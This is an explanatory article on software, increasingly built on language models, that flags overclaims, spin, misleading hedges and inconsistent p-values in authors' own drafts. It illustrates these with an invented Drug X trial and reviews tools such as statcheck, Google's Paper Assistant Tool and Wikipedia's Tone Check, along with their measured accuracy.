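# AI tools that flag misleading claims in users' own writing, and their effects on honesty norms

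## What do these tools do, and what counts as misleading?

Software that flags misleading claims reads a draft before publication and marks the sentences likely to give readers a wrong idea, usually with a short reason. Each mark is called a flag, and a flag on a passage with nothing wrong is a false flag. Most recent tools run on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read, judge and write prose. Their developers want more accurate drafts. Some also hope for a stronger honesty norm, a group's shared expectation about how accurate people's statements should be, backed by approval or blame. Few studies test exactly this kind of tool, so the closest evidence comes from software that checks Wikipedia edits, scientific manuscripts, peer reviews and social media posts.

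### The Drug X draft

Such a tool has to catch claims like the one in this invented example. In a randomised trial, researchers assign 120 patients by chance to the painkiller Drug X or a placebo, so that only luck and the drug can make the two groups differ. Before they start, they name one main outcome and five secondary ones. They find no significant effect on the main outcome (p = 0.21) but a significant improvement in one secondary outcome, pain at night (p = 0.03). They report all of this in their results section but end the abstract with "Drug X is effective against pain".

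*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a given statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here the model assumes that Drug X does nothing. If that were true, about 21 in 100 such trials would still show a difference at least as large as the one on the main outcome, and about 3 in 100 would show one at least as large as the night-time result. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the drug is useless, and a high one does not prove that it is, because 120 patients may have been too few to show a real effect.

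The p-value of 0.03 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested five outcomes. In draft guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculates that testing two independent outcomes at 0.05 each gives about a 10% chance of at least one false positive. For five independent outcomes, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Outcomes within one trial are usually correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat. One common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the night-time result would need a p-value below 0.01.

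Drug regulators therefore rely mostly on a study's main outcome, which they call the primary endpoint. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* treats primary endpoints as the basis for concluding that a study met its objectives. In an announcement reprinted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance about Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the agency warns that drawing conclusions without controlling for multiple outcomes can lead to "false or misleading representations" of a drug's effects.

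### False claims, overclaims, omissions and lies

A misleading claim leads a reasonable reader to a false belief, even if its words are literally true. The Drug X conclusion is misleading even if the drug later turns out to work, because it leads the reader to think that the trial showed an effect on pain in general. It is an overclaim, meaning that it is worded more strongly or more broadly than its evidence supports. "Effective" is too strong for one favourable result out of six, and "pain" is broader than pain at night.

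Small changes of wording can make a claim misleading in different ways. If the researchers had written "Drug X significantly reduced pain on the main outcome", the claim would be false, as anyone could see by checking it against p = 0.21. If they had written only "Drug X significantly reduced pain at night (p = 0.03)", the claim would be true, but the abstract would still mislead because it leaves out the main outcome and the other four secondary ones. Adding a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "suggests", does not fix this omission. "Drug X may be effective against pain" is more modest, but readers still would not learn that the result on the main outcome was not significant.

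Lying is a separate matter because it depends on what the writer believes. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by stating something they believe to be false, intending someone else to believe it. Researchers who call Drug X effective are lying if they privately think it is useless, even if it later turns out to work, but they are not lying if they sincerely believe the claim on thin evidence. The literally true sentence about pain at night is not a lie under this definition, even if the writer means to deceive. Philosophers call such a statement a palter, although some would widen the definition of lying to include it.

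An honest researcher and a dishonest one can publish the same misleading abstract. A tool can compare a draft's conclusion with its results and find a false claim, an overclaim or an omission, but it can't tell from the draft what the writer believed. Human readers have the same difficulty. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, consider it almost impossible to tell whether distorted reporting comes from poor training, imitation of common practice, unconscious bias or a wish to mislead. The tool can therefore warn that a sentence may mislead readers, but it has no basis for accusing the writer of dishonesty.

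Omissions can also be harder to find than the one in the Drug X draft, where the missing result appears a few pages away. If the researchers had left the main outcome out of the whole paper, a checker would need an outside document, such as the trial's public registration, to notice the gap. Some faults do not appear in any document. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a pre-submission checker that rebuilds and reruns selected experiments to find problems that cannot be seen in the manuscript alone.

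Medical researchers call the Drug X pattern spin, meaning reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results show. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* lists, among its usual forms, a claim of effectiveness that does not acknowledge a nonsignificant primary result. Spin is common, though rates vary a good deal with the field and with what the reviewers count. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, by Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), two reviewers read the reports of 71 trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, and found spin in 14 of the 22 trials with a nonsignificant main outcome, against 9 of the 46 with a significant one. Twelve reports relied on secondary outcomes, as in the Drug X example, and 20 used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging". In *Ninety‐Seven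 Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, 123 of 160 trials presented nonsignificant main results as signs of effectiveness.

Spin also influences expert readers, though not by much. Boutron and Ravaud describe a trial that randomly assigned 300 researchers to read cancer-trial abstracts either with spin or rewritten without it. The researchers rated how likely the treatment was to help patients on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who read the spun version rated it 0.71 points higher on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

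### Who sees the flag

An author-side tool shows its flags to the writer before publication, whereas most fact-checking happens afterward. On the social network X, for example, users attach community notes to public posts. The notes give readers context but don't change the posts. An author-side flag on the Drug X abstract would let the researchers change the sentence before any reader saw it. However, any correction would depend on the writer's willingness to act on the flag.

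That willingness may depend on who else can see the flags. Some tools hide them from gatekeepers, meaning the editors, reviewers, regulators or platforms that can refuse or remove a text. The machine-learning conference ICLR offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) in September 2026. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues promised in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that reviewers and chairs would have no access to the feedback, so an author could ignore every comment without anyone knowing.

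The AI conference AAAI did the opposite for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review, which the authors, the human reviewers and the people deciding on acceptance could read. By the committee's own account, the AI reviews had little influence, since only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered a voluntary survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

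Some arrangements fall between these. In late 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference, ICLR ran an earlier tool that commented on peer reviews instead of papers. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers received suggestions by email after submitting their reviews and could choose whether to revise. But the emails came from one of the conference's chairs, which gave the advice some official weight.

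Wikipedia's Tone Check warns people about promotional or biased wording while they edit. Its developers write on Wikimedia Phabricator that they want newcomers to fix such wording before experienced volunteers undo the edit. Promotional tone is related to overclaiming, but a boastful sentence may be well supported. The software also attaches a visible tag to any published edit during which the check appeared, as described in the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Introduce an edit tag that gets appended when ≥1 Tone Check*, which the developers completed in 2025. Wikipedia's page on tags explains that these tags appear in page histories and in the list of recent changes, so other editors can look for them. The tag shows that the writer saw a warning, but not whether the warning was right or whether the writer fixed the problem.

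### From statistical checkers to language-model reviewers

The first widely used tools of this kind, in the 2010s, checked numbers. The best known, statcheck, recalculates p-values from the other statistics reported with them. Such a tool would not flag the Drug X paper, because the paper's numbers are all correct and the problem is in a sentence of prose.

Checking that sentence against the results requires a system that can read both, and early attempts were unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that one system for reviewing machine-learning papers made frequent factual errors, and that reviews by the language model GPT-4 later matched human ones in fluency but not in depth or methodological rigour. Conferences began with narrow tasks. In 2024 NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, tried an assistant that helped authors verify their submission checklists. The ICLR and AAAI trials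 followed within two years.

PAT shows how far these tools have moved beyond asking a chatbot a single question. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one program splits the paper into themed segments and gives the harder ones more computing time. Other programs then examine each segment with access to the full paper, and a last one merges their reports and uses web search to remove invented references. PAT looks mainly for errors in proofs and experiments, so it is similar to the tool that the Drug X authors need, but not the same. The two jobs overlap, since an author quoted in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) lists "unsupported claims in experimental sections" among the problems that PAT helped to fix.

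### How to score a checker

A checker's accuracy can be measured by its recall, the share of faulty passages it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a draft has 10 overclaims and 200 sound sentences, and a tool flags 8 of the overclaims and 10 of the sound sentences. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 44% (8 of 18 flags). If a more careful writer's draft has 5 overclaims and 200 sound sentences, and the tool flags 4 of the overclaims and 10 of the sound sentences, recall is still 80% but precision falls to 29% (4 of 14 flags). The more careful writer therefore has more reason to distrust the tool, despite needing it less.

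Developers can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists 10 possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Ten readings should turn up one such error on average, among about 100 suggestions that somebody has to check. Their own pipeline, PAT, was built to avoid this trade-off. On 26 mathematics and computer-science papers with 29 known errors, it found 89.7% of the errors, against 55.2% for a single call to the same model. They give no matching figure for precision. The closest evidence is a survey of authors at two conferences, in which 55.8% at one and 64.8% at the other rated the feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

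Neither number shows whether a tool changes what people write. The best evidence for that is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which writers see flags. When a trial is not possible, researchers may use a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that were not randomly assigned, such as papers submitted to a journal before and after it adopts a checker. Any difference between those papers could have another cause, such as a stricter editor appointed in the same month.

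### Forethought's design for rhetoric highlighting

*Design Sketches* (2025) sets out the fullest published plan for a general-purpose tool. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, and proposes "rhetoric highlighting", software that would mark persuasive but misleading passages wherever people read or write. Forethought hopes, among other things, that this would make honesty the best policy. The software would flag problems such as emotionally loaded language, selective quotation, misrepresented citations and misused statistics. It would underline minor problems subtly, mark different kinds of manipulation in different colours, and show a one-line explanation when the user hovers over a mark.

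The same system would have a "write mode" for authors. Forethought compares it to a linter, a program that points out suspect lines of code, and suggests an editor plugin as a first product. The plugin would warn about ambiguous phrasing, hedges that shift a sentence's meaning and claims that readers are likely to misread. A companion tool would show a citation beside the relevant passage of the cited paper, so the author could check whether the passage supports the claim.

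The processing has five steps, which the Drug X abstract can illustrate:

1. The software breaks the text into explicit and implied claims. The explicit claim is that Drug X is effective against pain; the implied one is that this trial showed it.
2. It retrieves relevant passages from cited works and other background. For Drug X that means the results section and, ideally, the trial's registration.
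3. Classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories, look for each type of rhetorical problem. Here one should detect a conclusion that rests on a favourable secondary outcome.
4. The software estimates how serious each problem is. This one is serious, since doctors may read only the abstract.
5. It chooses which flags to show, weighing severity, clarity and repetition, so that the author does not get the same complaint about every paragraph.

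A useful flag at the end of this process might read: "The main outcome showed no significant effect (p = 0.21). This conclusion relies on one of five secondary outcomes." Forethought reports no tests of the design. It says early versions of the assessment technology exist but that nobody has yet built them into a smooth reading experience.

Forethought's cost estimate assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software makes five calls to a language model for every sentence, and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers charge), an hour of reading uses 3 million tokens. At December 2025 prices, that cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Forethought considers this too much for most people to pay for everything they read. The cost per reader is lower when writers check their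 own drafts, because one check serves all later readers. On the same assumptions, a 20-page manuscript needs 2 million tokens, or about 67 cents at the lowest price, and AAAI's much more elaborate reviews cost less than $1 per paper. A plugin that rechecked the whole manuscript after every edit would incur the cost of a full check each time.

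## How can software measure how strongly a claim is worded?

The simplest way to look for overclaims is to measure how certain each sentence sounds. "Drug X is effective against pain" sounds more certain than "Drug X may be effective against pain", and software can detect the difference without the harder step of comparing the claim with the trial's results. It finds the words that weaken or strengthen a claim, works out which part of the sentence each word applies to, and gives the sentence a score or a category.

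### Finding hedges and working out what they govern

Besides hedges, the software looks for boosters, words such as "clearly" or "undoubtedly" that strengthen a claim. A short word list is enough to start with. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list of 12 hedges and seven boosters to analyse language models' explanations of their moral verdicts. Its software ignores a match if "not", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it, so "not clearly" does not count as a booster.

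Word lists fail when a word has several uses. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes a collection of more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and biology abstracts, in which two linguists marked every hedge. "Appear" is a hedge in "the drug appears to work" but not in a sentence about when larvae appear. "Or" expressed uncertainty in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports, where a doctor may be choosing between two diagnoses, but in only 9% in the abstracts. A checker tuned on one of these kinds of text would misclassify many uses of "or" in the other.

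A hedge's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. Under BioScope's rules, the scope of a verb like "may" normally runs from the word itself to the end of its clause. In the invented sentence "Drug X may be effective against pain, and it clearly reduced pain at night", "may" therefore weakens the claim about pain in general but not the claim about night-time pain. A program that only counted words would find one hedge and one booster and might treat them as cancelling out. Scope can also include words before the hedge, as in "The treatment seems to be successful", where the uncertainty also covers "The treatment".

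People find this difficult too. Vincze and colleagues measured agreement between the two linguists with an F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the full biology papers, their agreement was 77.6 out of 100 on which words were hedges and 62.5 on exactly which words each hedge applied to.

In 2010, 23 teams competed to automate both steps, using BioScope's biology texts and a new set of Wikipedia paragraphs. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, report the best F-scores:

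| Task | Best F-score |
|---|---|
| Finding uncertain sentences in biology papers | 86.4 |
| Finding uncertain or vague sentences in Wikipedia | 60.2 |
| Finding each hedge and its exact scope in biology papers | 57.3 |

For comparison, a checker with 80% recall and 44% precision has an F-score of about 57. The scope result understates how useful the programs were, because the organisers counted an answer as wrong if it included even one extra punctuation mark. The Wikipedia result reflects a real weakness, since the winning program missed almost half of the sentences it was meant to find.

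### From hedges to a certainty score

Once a program has found the hedges, it could count them and treat sentences with more hedges as less certain. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) tested this idea on scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts. Trained readers rated how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with the ratings, so it accounted for about 30% of their variation. One reason is that writers can express doubt without hedging. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" is plainly uncertain but contains no word from the standard hedge lists.

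Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a small language model built for scientific text, to predict the ratings directly. Its predictions correlated with the readers' ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and 0.57 on randomly chosen findings. A formula based only on the frequency of each hedge had a correlation of about zero on both, largely because few ordinary findings contain any hedges.

They also broke certainty down into six aspects: numbers, extent, probability, conditions, suggestions for action, and framing (how confidently the writers present their own interpretation). "We conclude that Drug X possibly reduces pain" is certain in its framing but uncertain about probability. A tool could use these aspects to point to the part of a sentence that sounds too strong. Readers rated a finding as much less certain overall when its probability was in doubt, but only slightly less certain when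 a number was approximate, so changing "30%" to "about 30%" does little to soften a claim.

### How recent language models do

A language model can carry out these steps from written instructions, with no special training. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for listing phrases such as "highly likely" and "doubt that" while leaving out the sentence's factual content. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to score, from 0 to 100, how probable the writer thinks a statement is, judging from the hedges. The model consistently gave "almost certain" a higher score than "unlikely". That is a fairly easy test, and an author would also need the scores to match how readers understand the phrases.

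Models are still weak at identifying scope (the part of a sentence that a word applies to), at least in the closely related problem of negation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models shown a few examples could identify negative words and their scope to some extent, but not perfectly, and that their success depended on the required answer format.

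In the most direct comparison of old and new methods, the older method was the most accurate. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, tested whether several systems could tell which of 975 sentences from journal articles expressed uncertainty. Their own program, UnScientify, which relies on hand-written patterns, was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 79.9% for RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the task, and 73.8% for GPT-4 with its best prompt. However, they found some of the test sentences by searching for known uncertainty words, which may have favoured a pattern-based program. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the much stronger models of 2026 may well do better.

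The sentences that matter most to a tool that looks for overclaims are those that express no uncertainty, because it might flag them. When UnScientify labelled a sentence as free of uncertainty, it was right 95% of the time, against 78% for GPT-4. But it found only 69% of the sentences that were free of uncertainty, while GPT-4 found 74%. GPT-4's answers also varied on 98 of the 975 sentences when Ningrum and colleagues ran the best prompt three times. A less random setting reduced the number to between 35 and 65, depending on the prompt. In a writing tool, this inconsistency would make some flags appear or disappear when the author rechecked an unchanged draft.

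### The ladder from correlation to causation

A claim's strength depends partly on how certain it sounds and partly on whether it describes a correlation or a cause. "Coffee drinkers definitely have fewer strokes" confidently states a correlation, while "coffee may prevent strokes" tentatively states a cause. Researchers who study exaggeration in health news therefore sort claims on a scale from correlation to causation.

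*Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2019) simplified an earlier seven-level scale to four categories. The table applies them to four rewordings of the Drug X conclusion, from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Deciding words | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| "Larger trials of Drug X are needed." | None | No relationship stated |
| "Drug X was associated with less pain." | "associated with" | Correlational |
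| "Drug X may reduce pain." | "may" and "reduce" | Conditional causal |
| "Drug X reduces pain." | "reduces" | Direct causal |

The researchers' original wording, "effective against pain", also belongs on the top rung. The rules in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) would also put "Drug X can reduce pain" there, although the older seven-level scale gave "can" its own level, below outright causal statements.

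All four versions leave out the result on the main outcome. The second is also weaker than it needs to be in one respect, because a randomised trial, unlike an observational study, is designed to test for a cause. An accurate conclusion would be "Drug X did not significantly reduce pain on the main outcome". Under the 2020 rules, however, a negative finding gets the label for its causal wording, so this sentence would be placed at the same top level as the overclaim it replaces.

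The ladder works better for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone a treatment, because such studies can rarely justify direct causal wording on their own. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,061 hand-labelled conclusion sentences from medical abstracts. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.88, which is the average F-score across the four categories, where 1 is perfect. They then ran it on the abstracts of observational studies. Among 28,217 English-language papers that reported some relationship, 32.4% used direct causal language at least once, and they saw no obvious increase between 2013 and 2019.

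In the 2020 study, Yu and colleagues compared 6,244 press releases about observational studies with the papers they announced, all of which had abstracts that drew only correlational conclusions. They counted a release as exaggerated if its headline made a direct causal claim or, when the headline made no claim, if the first two sentences did. They found that 22% of the releases were exaggerated. The rate was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journal publishers, and it had declined slightly since 2010. An earlier manual analysis of 462 British press releases had found exaggeration in 33%, or 19% when the researchers ignored small differences in strength, so the automated estimate is plausible.

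Whether software can judge individual cases reliably is less clear. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) assembled 663 pairs of sentences from press releases and abstracts, using experts' ratings of their strength. The press release exaggerated the abstract's claim in 144 pairs, matched it in 406 and understated it in 113. Their best system classified each sentence by the strength of its claim, then compared the two levels. It reached a macro-F1 of 61 out of 100, whereas a program that always predicted "same strength" would score about 25. It had the most trouble with direct causal claims, which are the most important ones for an overclaim checker to recognise.

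Some of the difficulty came from rating the strength of single sentences. Wright and Augenstein trained their system on labels from the two studies by Yu's group, but on the experts' sentences it scored about 64 for press releases and 65 for abstracts, far below the 88 that the 2019 classifier achieved on its own group's labels. The two systems used different language models, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that the groups define the lowest level of the scale differently. Yu's group uses it for sentences that mention no relationship, while the experts use it for sentences stating that no relationship exists. A high score on one group's labels is therefore weak evidence that a tool would agree with other experts.

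The choice of measure can change whether reports of research appear exaggerated. Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with news reports of the same findings and found that the news versions sounded less certain on average. This is compatible with the evidence of exaggeration in press releases, because a journalist who replaces an exact figure with "roughly a third" makes the finding sound less certain but can still turn a correlation into a cause in the same sentence.

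### Promotional words

Researchers can also oversell a study without strengthening its central claim. If the Drug X abstract called the trial "novel" or its results "unprecedented", the claim about pain would be no stronger, but readers might think the work more important than it is. Grant applicants have an obvious reason to use the same words.

The Wikipedia part of the 2010 competition was an early test of software on this kind of language. Its organisers drew on Wikipedia's warnings about "weasel words", which make a statement sound important while leaving it vague or unsupported. Farkas and colleagues counted ordinary hedges as weasel words, along with words of praise such as "superior", "excellent" and "legendary", and generalisations such as "widely". The best F-score, 60.2, covers all of these together, so it does not show how well the programs recognised praise alone. Wikipedia's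 Tone Check now uses a language model to look for similar wording.

The most successful programs for the biology papers examined each word together with its neighbours, because hedges there follow fairly regular patterns. On Wikipedia, the best programs looked only at which words a sentence contained, regardless of order. Farkas and colleagues suggest that weasel words were too varied for the surrounding words to help much.

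Whether a word like "novel" or "largest" exaggerates depends on context. "The largest trial of Drug X so far" may be a plain fact, and a method can really be new. A program can easily find every "novel" in an abstract, but it would have to search earlier research to check whether each use is accurate.

### Justified confidence and empty hedges

Any method that looks only at wording can wrongly flag a strong claim that the evidence supports. If five large trials had shown that Drug X relieves pain, "Drug X is effective against pain" would be accurate, but such a method could still flag it. An author who then added "may" would make the sentence less informative.

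Writers also sometimes add "may" or "suggests" without real doubt, either out of habit or to protect themselves from criticism while still leaving readers with a strong impression, as some advertisers do. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that existing methods do not separate such hedges from expressions of real doubt. The distinction matters more now that people draft text with AI, because a language model's hedges are a poor guide to which claims need checking. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of language models' wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way to tell wrong answers from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

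Some hedges in a paper apply to other people's results. "Earlier trials suggested that Drug X might relieve pain" contains two hedges, but neither softens the authors' own conclusion. UnScientify is designed to handle this by recording whether each uncertain statement concerns the present study or a previous one.

Conventions also vary with language and country. Yu and colleagues compared the English abstracts of observational studies published in different languages. Direct causal wording appeared in 71% of abstracts from German-language papers, 49% from French, 32% from English and 27% from Portuguese. The German-language figure comes from only 34 papers. Among papers written in English, the rate was 42% for authors in Germany and 28% for those in the United States. The comparison did not adjust for the type of observational study, so some of the differences may come from the research rather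 than from writing habits.

A tool that flagged all direct causal wording in such papers would flag German authors about 1.5 times as often as American ones. Many of those flags would be correct, since observational studies seldom prove a cause. But earlier linguistic research found that German translations of English scientific texts tend to state claims more strongly than the originals. Some German authors may therefore be following the habits of their own language when they write in English, without meaning to claim more than their American colleagues.

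## How can software tell when a claim goes beyond its evidence?

Software has to compare a strong claim with its evidence to tell whether the claim is justified. Sometimes the evidence is in the same sentence, as when a paper prints a test result beside its p-value, and the software can check the claim with simple arithmetic. More often, it has to find the evidence in a cited source or in the paper's own results and then judge how strong a claim that evidence supports. Checks that rely on judgement can catch more kinds of overclaim, but their flags are harder to verify.

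### Recomputing p-values

Psychologists usually report a statistical test as a set of linked numbers, such as "t(28) = 1.90, p = .04". The 1.90 is the test statistic, which measures an effect relative to the random variation in the data. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of participants. The p-value follows from these two numbers, so anyone can check it. Here it should be about .07, so a paper that reports .04 presents a nonsignificant result as significant.

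Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, introduced statcheck to find such errors automatically. The program works in four steps:

1. It converts the paper to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes.
3. It recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
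4. It flags any mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the recalculated value falls on the other side of 0.05.

The statcheck program allows for rounding when it checks a reported p-value. For "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", calculating p from 2.0 gives 0.055, which looks like an error. But 2.0 may have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and 2.05 gives a p-value of 0.0498, so statcheck doesn't flag the result.

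Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 psychology articles and found readable results in 16,695 of them. About half of these had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. A flag does not show which number is wrong. According to the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the mistake may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom instead of the p-value.

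Statcheck is accurate on the results it can read, but it misses many others. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) put its accuracy at between 96.2% and 99.9%, and the statcheck website repeats these figures. They cover only the results that the program extracted, which were 685 of the 1,120 in the test set (61%), according to Pleunes (2025) in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*. The program usually can't read tables, and it skips any result with another number, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value.

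Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, found that a semicolon in place of a comma was enough to make statcheck miss a result. The program also mistook other squared statistics for the chi-squared test. Böschen recommends not using statcheck at all. That seems too harsh for authors who follow APA style closely, since the program still finds real errors in their papers. But authors in other fields may get a clean report because the program detected none of their results.

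Language models can read more formats. Pleunes used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to find the numbers and ordinary code to recalculate the p-values. This version found 805 of 869 results, or 92.6%, and classified 97–99% of them correctly. The 92.6% is not fully comparable with the 61%, because Pleunes left out eight articles whose tables were missing from the web versions. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that extracts results from tables and can recalculate their p-values.

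### The dispute over corrected p-values

Suppose the Drug X researchers correct the night-time result for having tested five outcomes. They multiply the p-value of 0.03 by five and report 0.15, rather than lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Statcheck would flag a gross inconsistency, because the test statistic still implies a p-value of 0.03. If they had skipped the correction and reported 0.03, statcheck would have flagged nothing.

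Schmidt (2016) raised this objection in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, after the statcheck project posted automated reports on two of his papers. The program flagged 18 results in the first paper. By Schmidt's count, 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false flags, mostly on p-values that he and his co-authors had properly corrected. In the second paper, he counted 1 correct flag and 16 false ones. Across both papers, 14% of the flags were correct.

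Nuijten and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their original paper but thought it would make little difference, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of the correction in the Drug X example. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of about 800 papers in his collection. The 2017 follow-up concluded that corrections were more common than first estimated, but that they did not explain the high error rates in psychology. In the figures that Pleunes reprints from it, corrections were associated with 97 of 798 inconsistencies, or 12%. The share ranged from zero for two types of correction to a third for the Greenhouse-Geisser correction, which is closely related to the one Schmidt used.

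Both sides can be right, because statistical corrections may barely change the estimate of how often psychologists misreport p-values, even if an author who regularly uses them gets mostly false flags.

Statcheck's accuracy figures also depend on what counts as an error, which is disputed. On its default setting, the program flagged 60 of the 685 results in the follow-up study. Under the more lenient definition, 34 of those flags were right, a precision of 57%. A stricter definition also made it an error to print "p = .000" or to print a corrected p-value beside uncorrected degrees of freedom, as Schmidt had done. Under that definition, 52 of the 60 flags were right, or 87%. Overall accuracy changed much less, from 96.2% to 98.8%, because most of the results were correct and unflagged under either definition.

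### Checking a claim against the source it cites

Many claims in a draft depend on other people's work. If the Drug X paper states that earlier trials found the drug effective, a checker has to confirm that those trials exist, retrieve them and decide whether they support the sentence. Ordinary software can do the first step by searching a bibliographic database, but the last step requires a language model.

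*SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system that writes a paper from a research project's code and results, checking the draft along the way. The system consists of 30 language-model agents with specialised jobs. One, the citation auditor, compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited paper and marks the citation as supported, unsupported or unverifiable.

To test the auditor, Nguyen and Bagci changed five citations in a finished paper to point to the wrong sources. The auditor flagged all five in each of three runs and did not flag any of six unchanged citations. It also found two real miscitations in a paper that an earlier version of the system had written.

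This is a small test, and wrong sources are easier to spot than exaggerated claims. Because the auditor reads only abstracts, it would also miss some overclaims. If another author cited the Drug X paper as evidence that the drug is effective against pain, the auditor would probably mark the citation as supported, because the abstract makes that claim and the result that contradicts it appears only in the body of the paper.

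In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) ran a much larger test. Their system records each claim in a ledger with a packet of evidence. A language-model agent then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, does not establish it, or is mixed. The system sends the claim back to the author unless the evidence supports it.

The test used 2,335 claims from three public fact-checking collections. The agent chose the right label for 68% of them, whereas labelling every claim as supported would have been right for 39%. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem (89%), but also 295 of the 900 supported ones (33%).

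The agent correctly labelled 85% of scientific claims paired with abstracts and 59% of claims about climate change. It did worst on mixed evidence, where it labelled 44 of 192 claims correctly, though it may have sent some of the others back under a different label. Mixed evidence is the category closest to ordinary overclaiming, in which a source supports only part of what the draft states. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the agent was given the evidence instead of having to find it.

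### Detecting spin in clinical trials

Clinical trials are a good place to compare claims with results, because researchers are supposed to name their main outcome in advance. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, use an earlier classification that divides spin into three kinds. Each could appear in the Drug X abstract:

| Kind of spin | Example |
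|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | The abstract leaves out the main outcome. |
| Inappropriate interpretation | The abstract calls the drug effective although the main outcome was not significant. |
| Inappropriate extrapolation | The abstract recommends the drug for children after a trial in adults. |

In 2020, Anna Koroleva and colleagues built DeSpin, an early prototype tool for authors and reviewers to find spin. It combined hand-written rules with small language models for subtasks such as extracting the outcomes from a report and comparing the planned main outcome with the reported ones. That comparison can reveal outcome switching, in which researchers quietly replace a disappointing main outcome with a more favourable one.

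The comparison is difficult because researchers use different words for the same outcome. In the data Koroleva's group collected, "glycaemic control" counts as a match for HbA1c, a blood test used to monitor diabetes, but "systolic BP" does not match "blood pressure" because it covers only one of the two standard readings.

Ajdovec and colleagues tested four small language models on 2,496 such pairs, without training them for the task. A majority vote among three models did best, with an F-score of 0.78 and an accuracy of 90%. Answering "different" every time would have been right 79% of the time. In 2019, Koroleva's group reported F-scores of 0.87 to 0.90 with models it had trained on the task, but its test data included duplicate pairs, which may have made the test easier.

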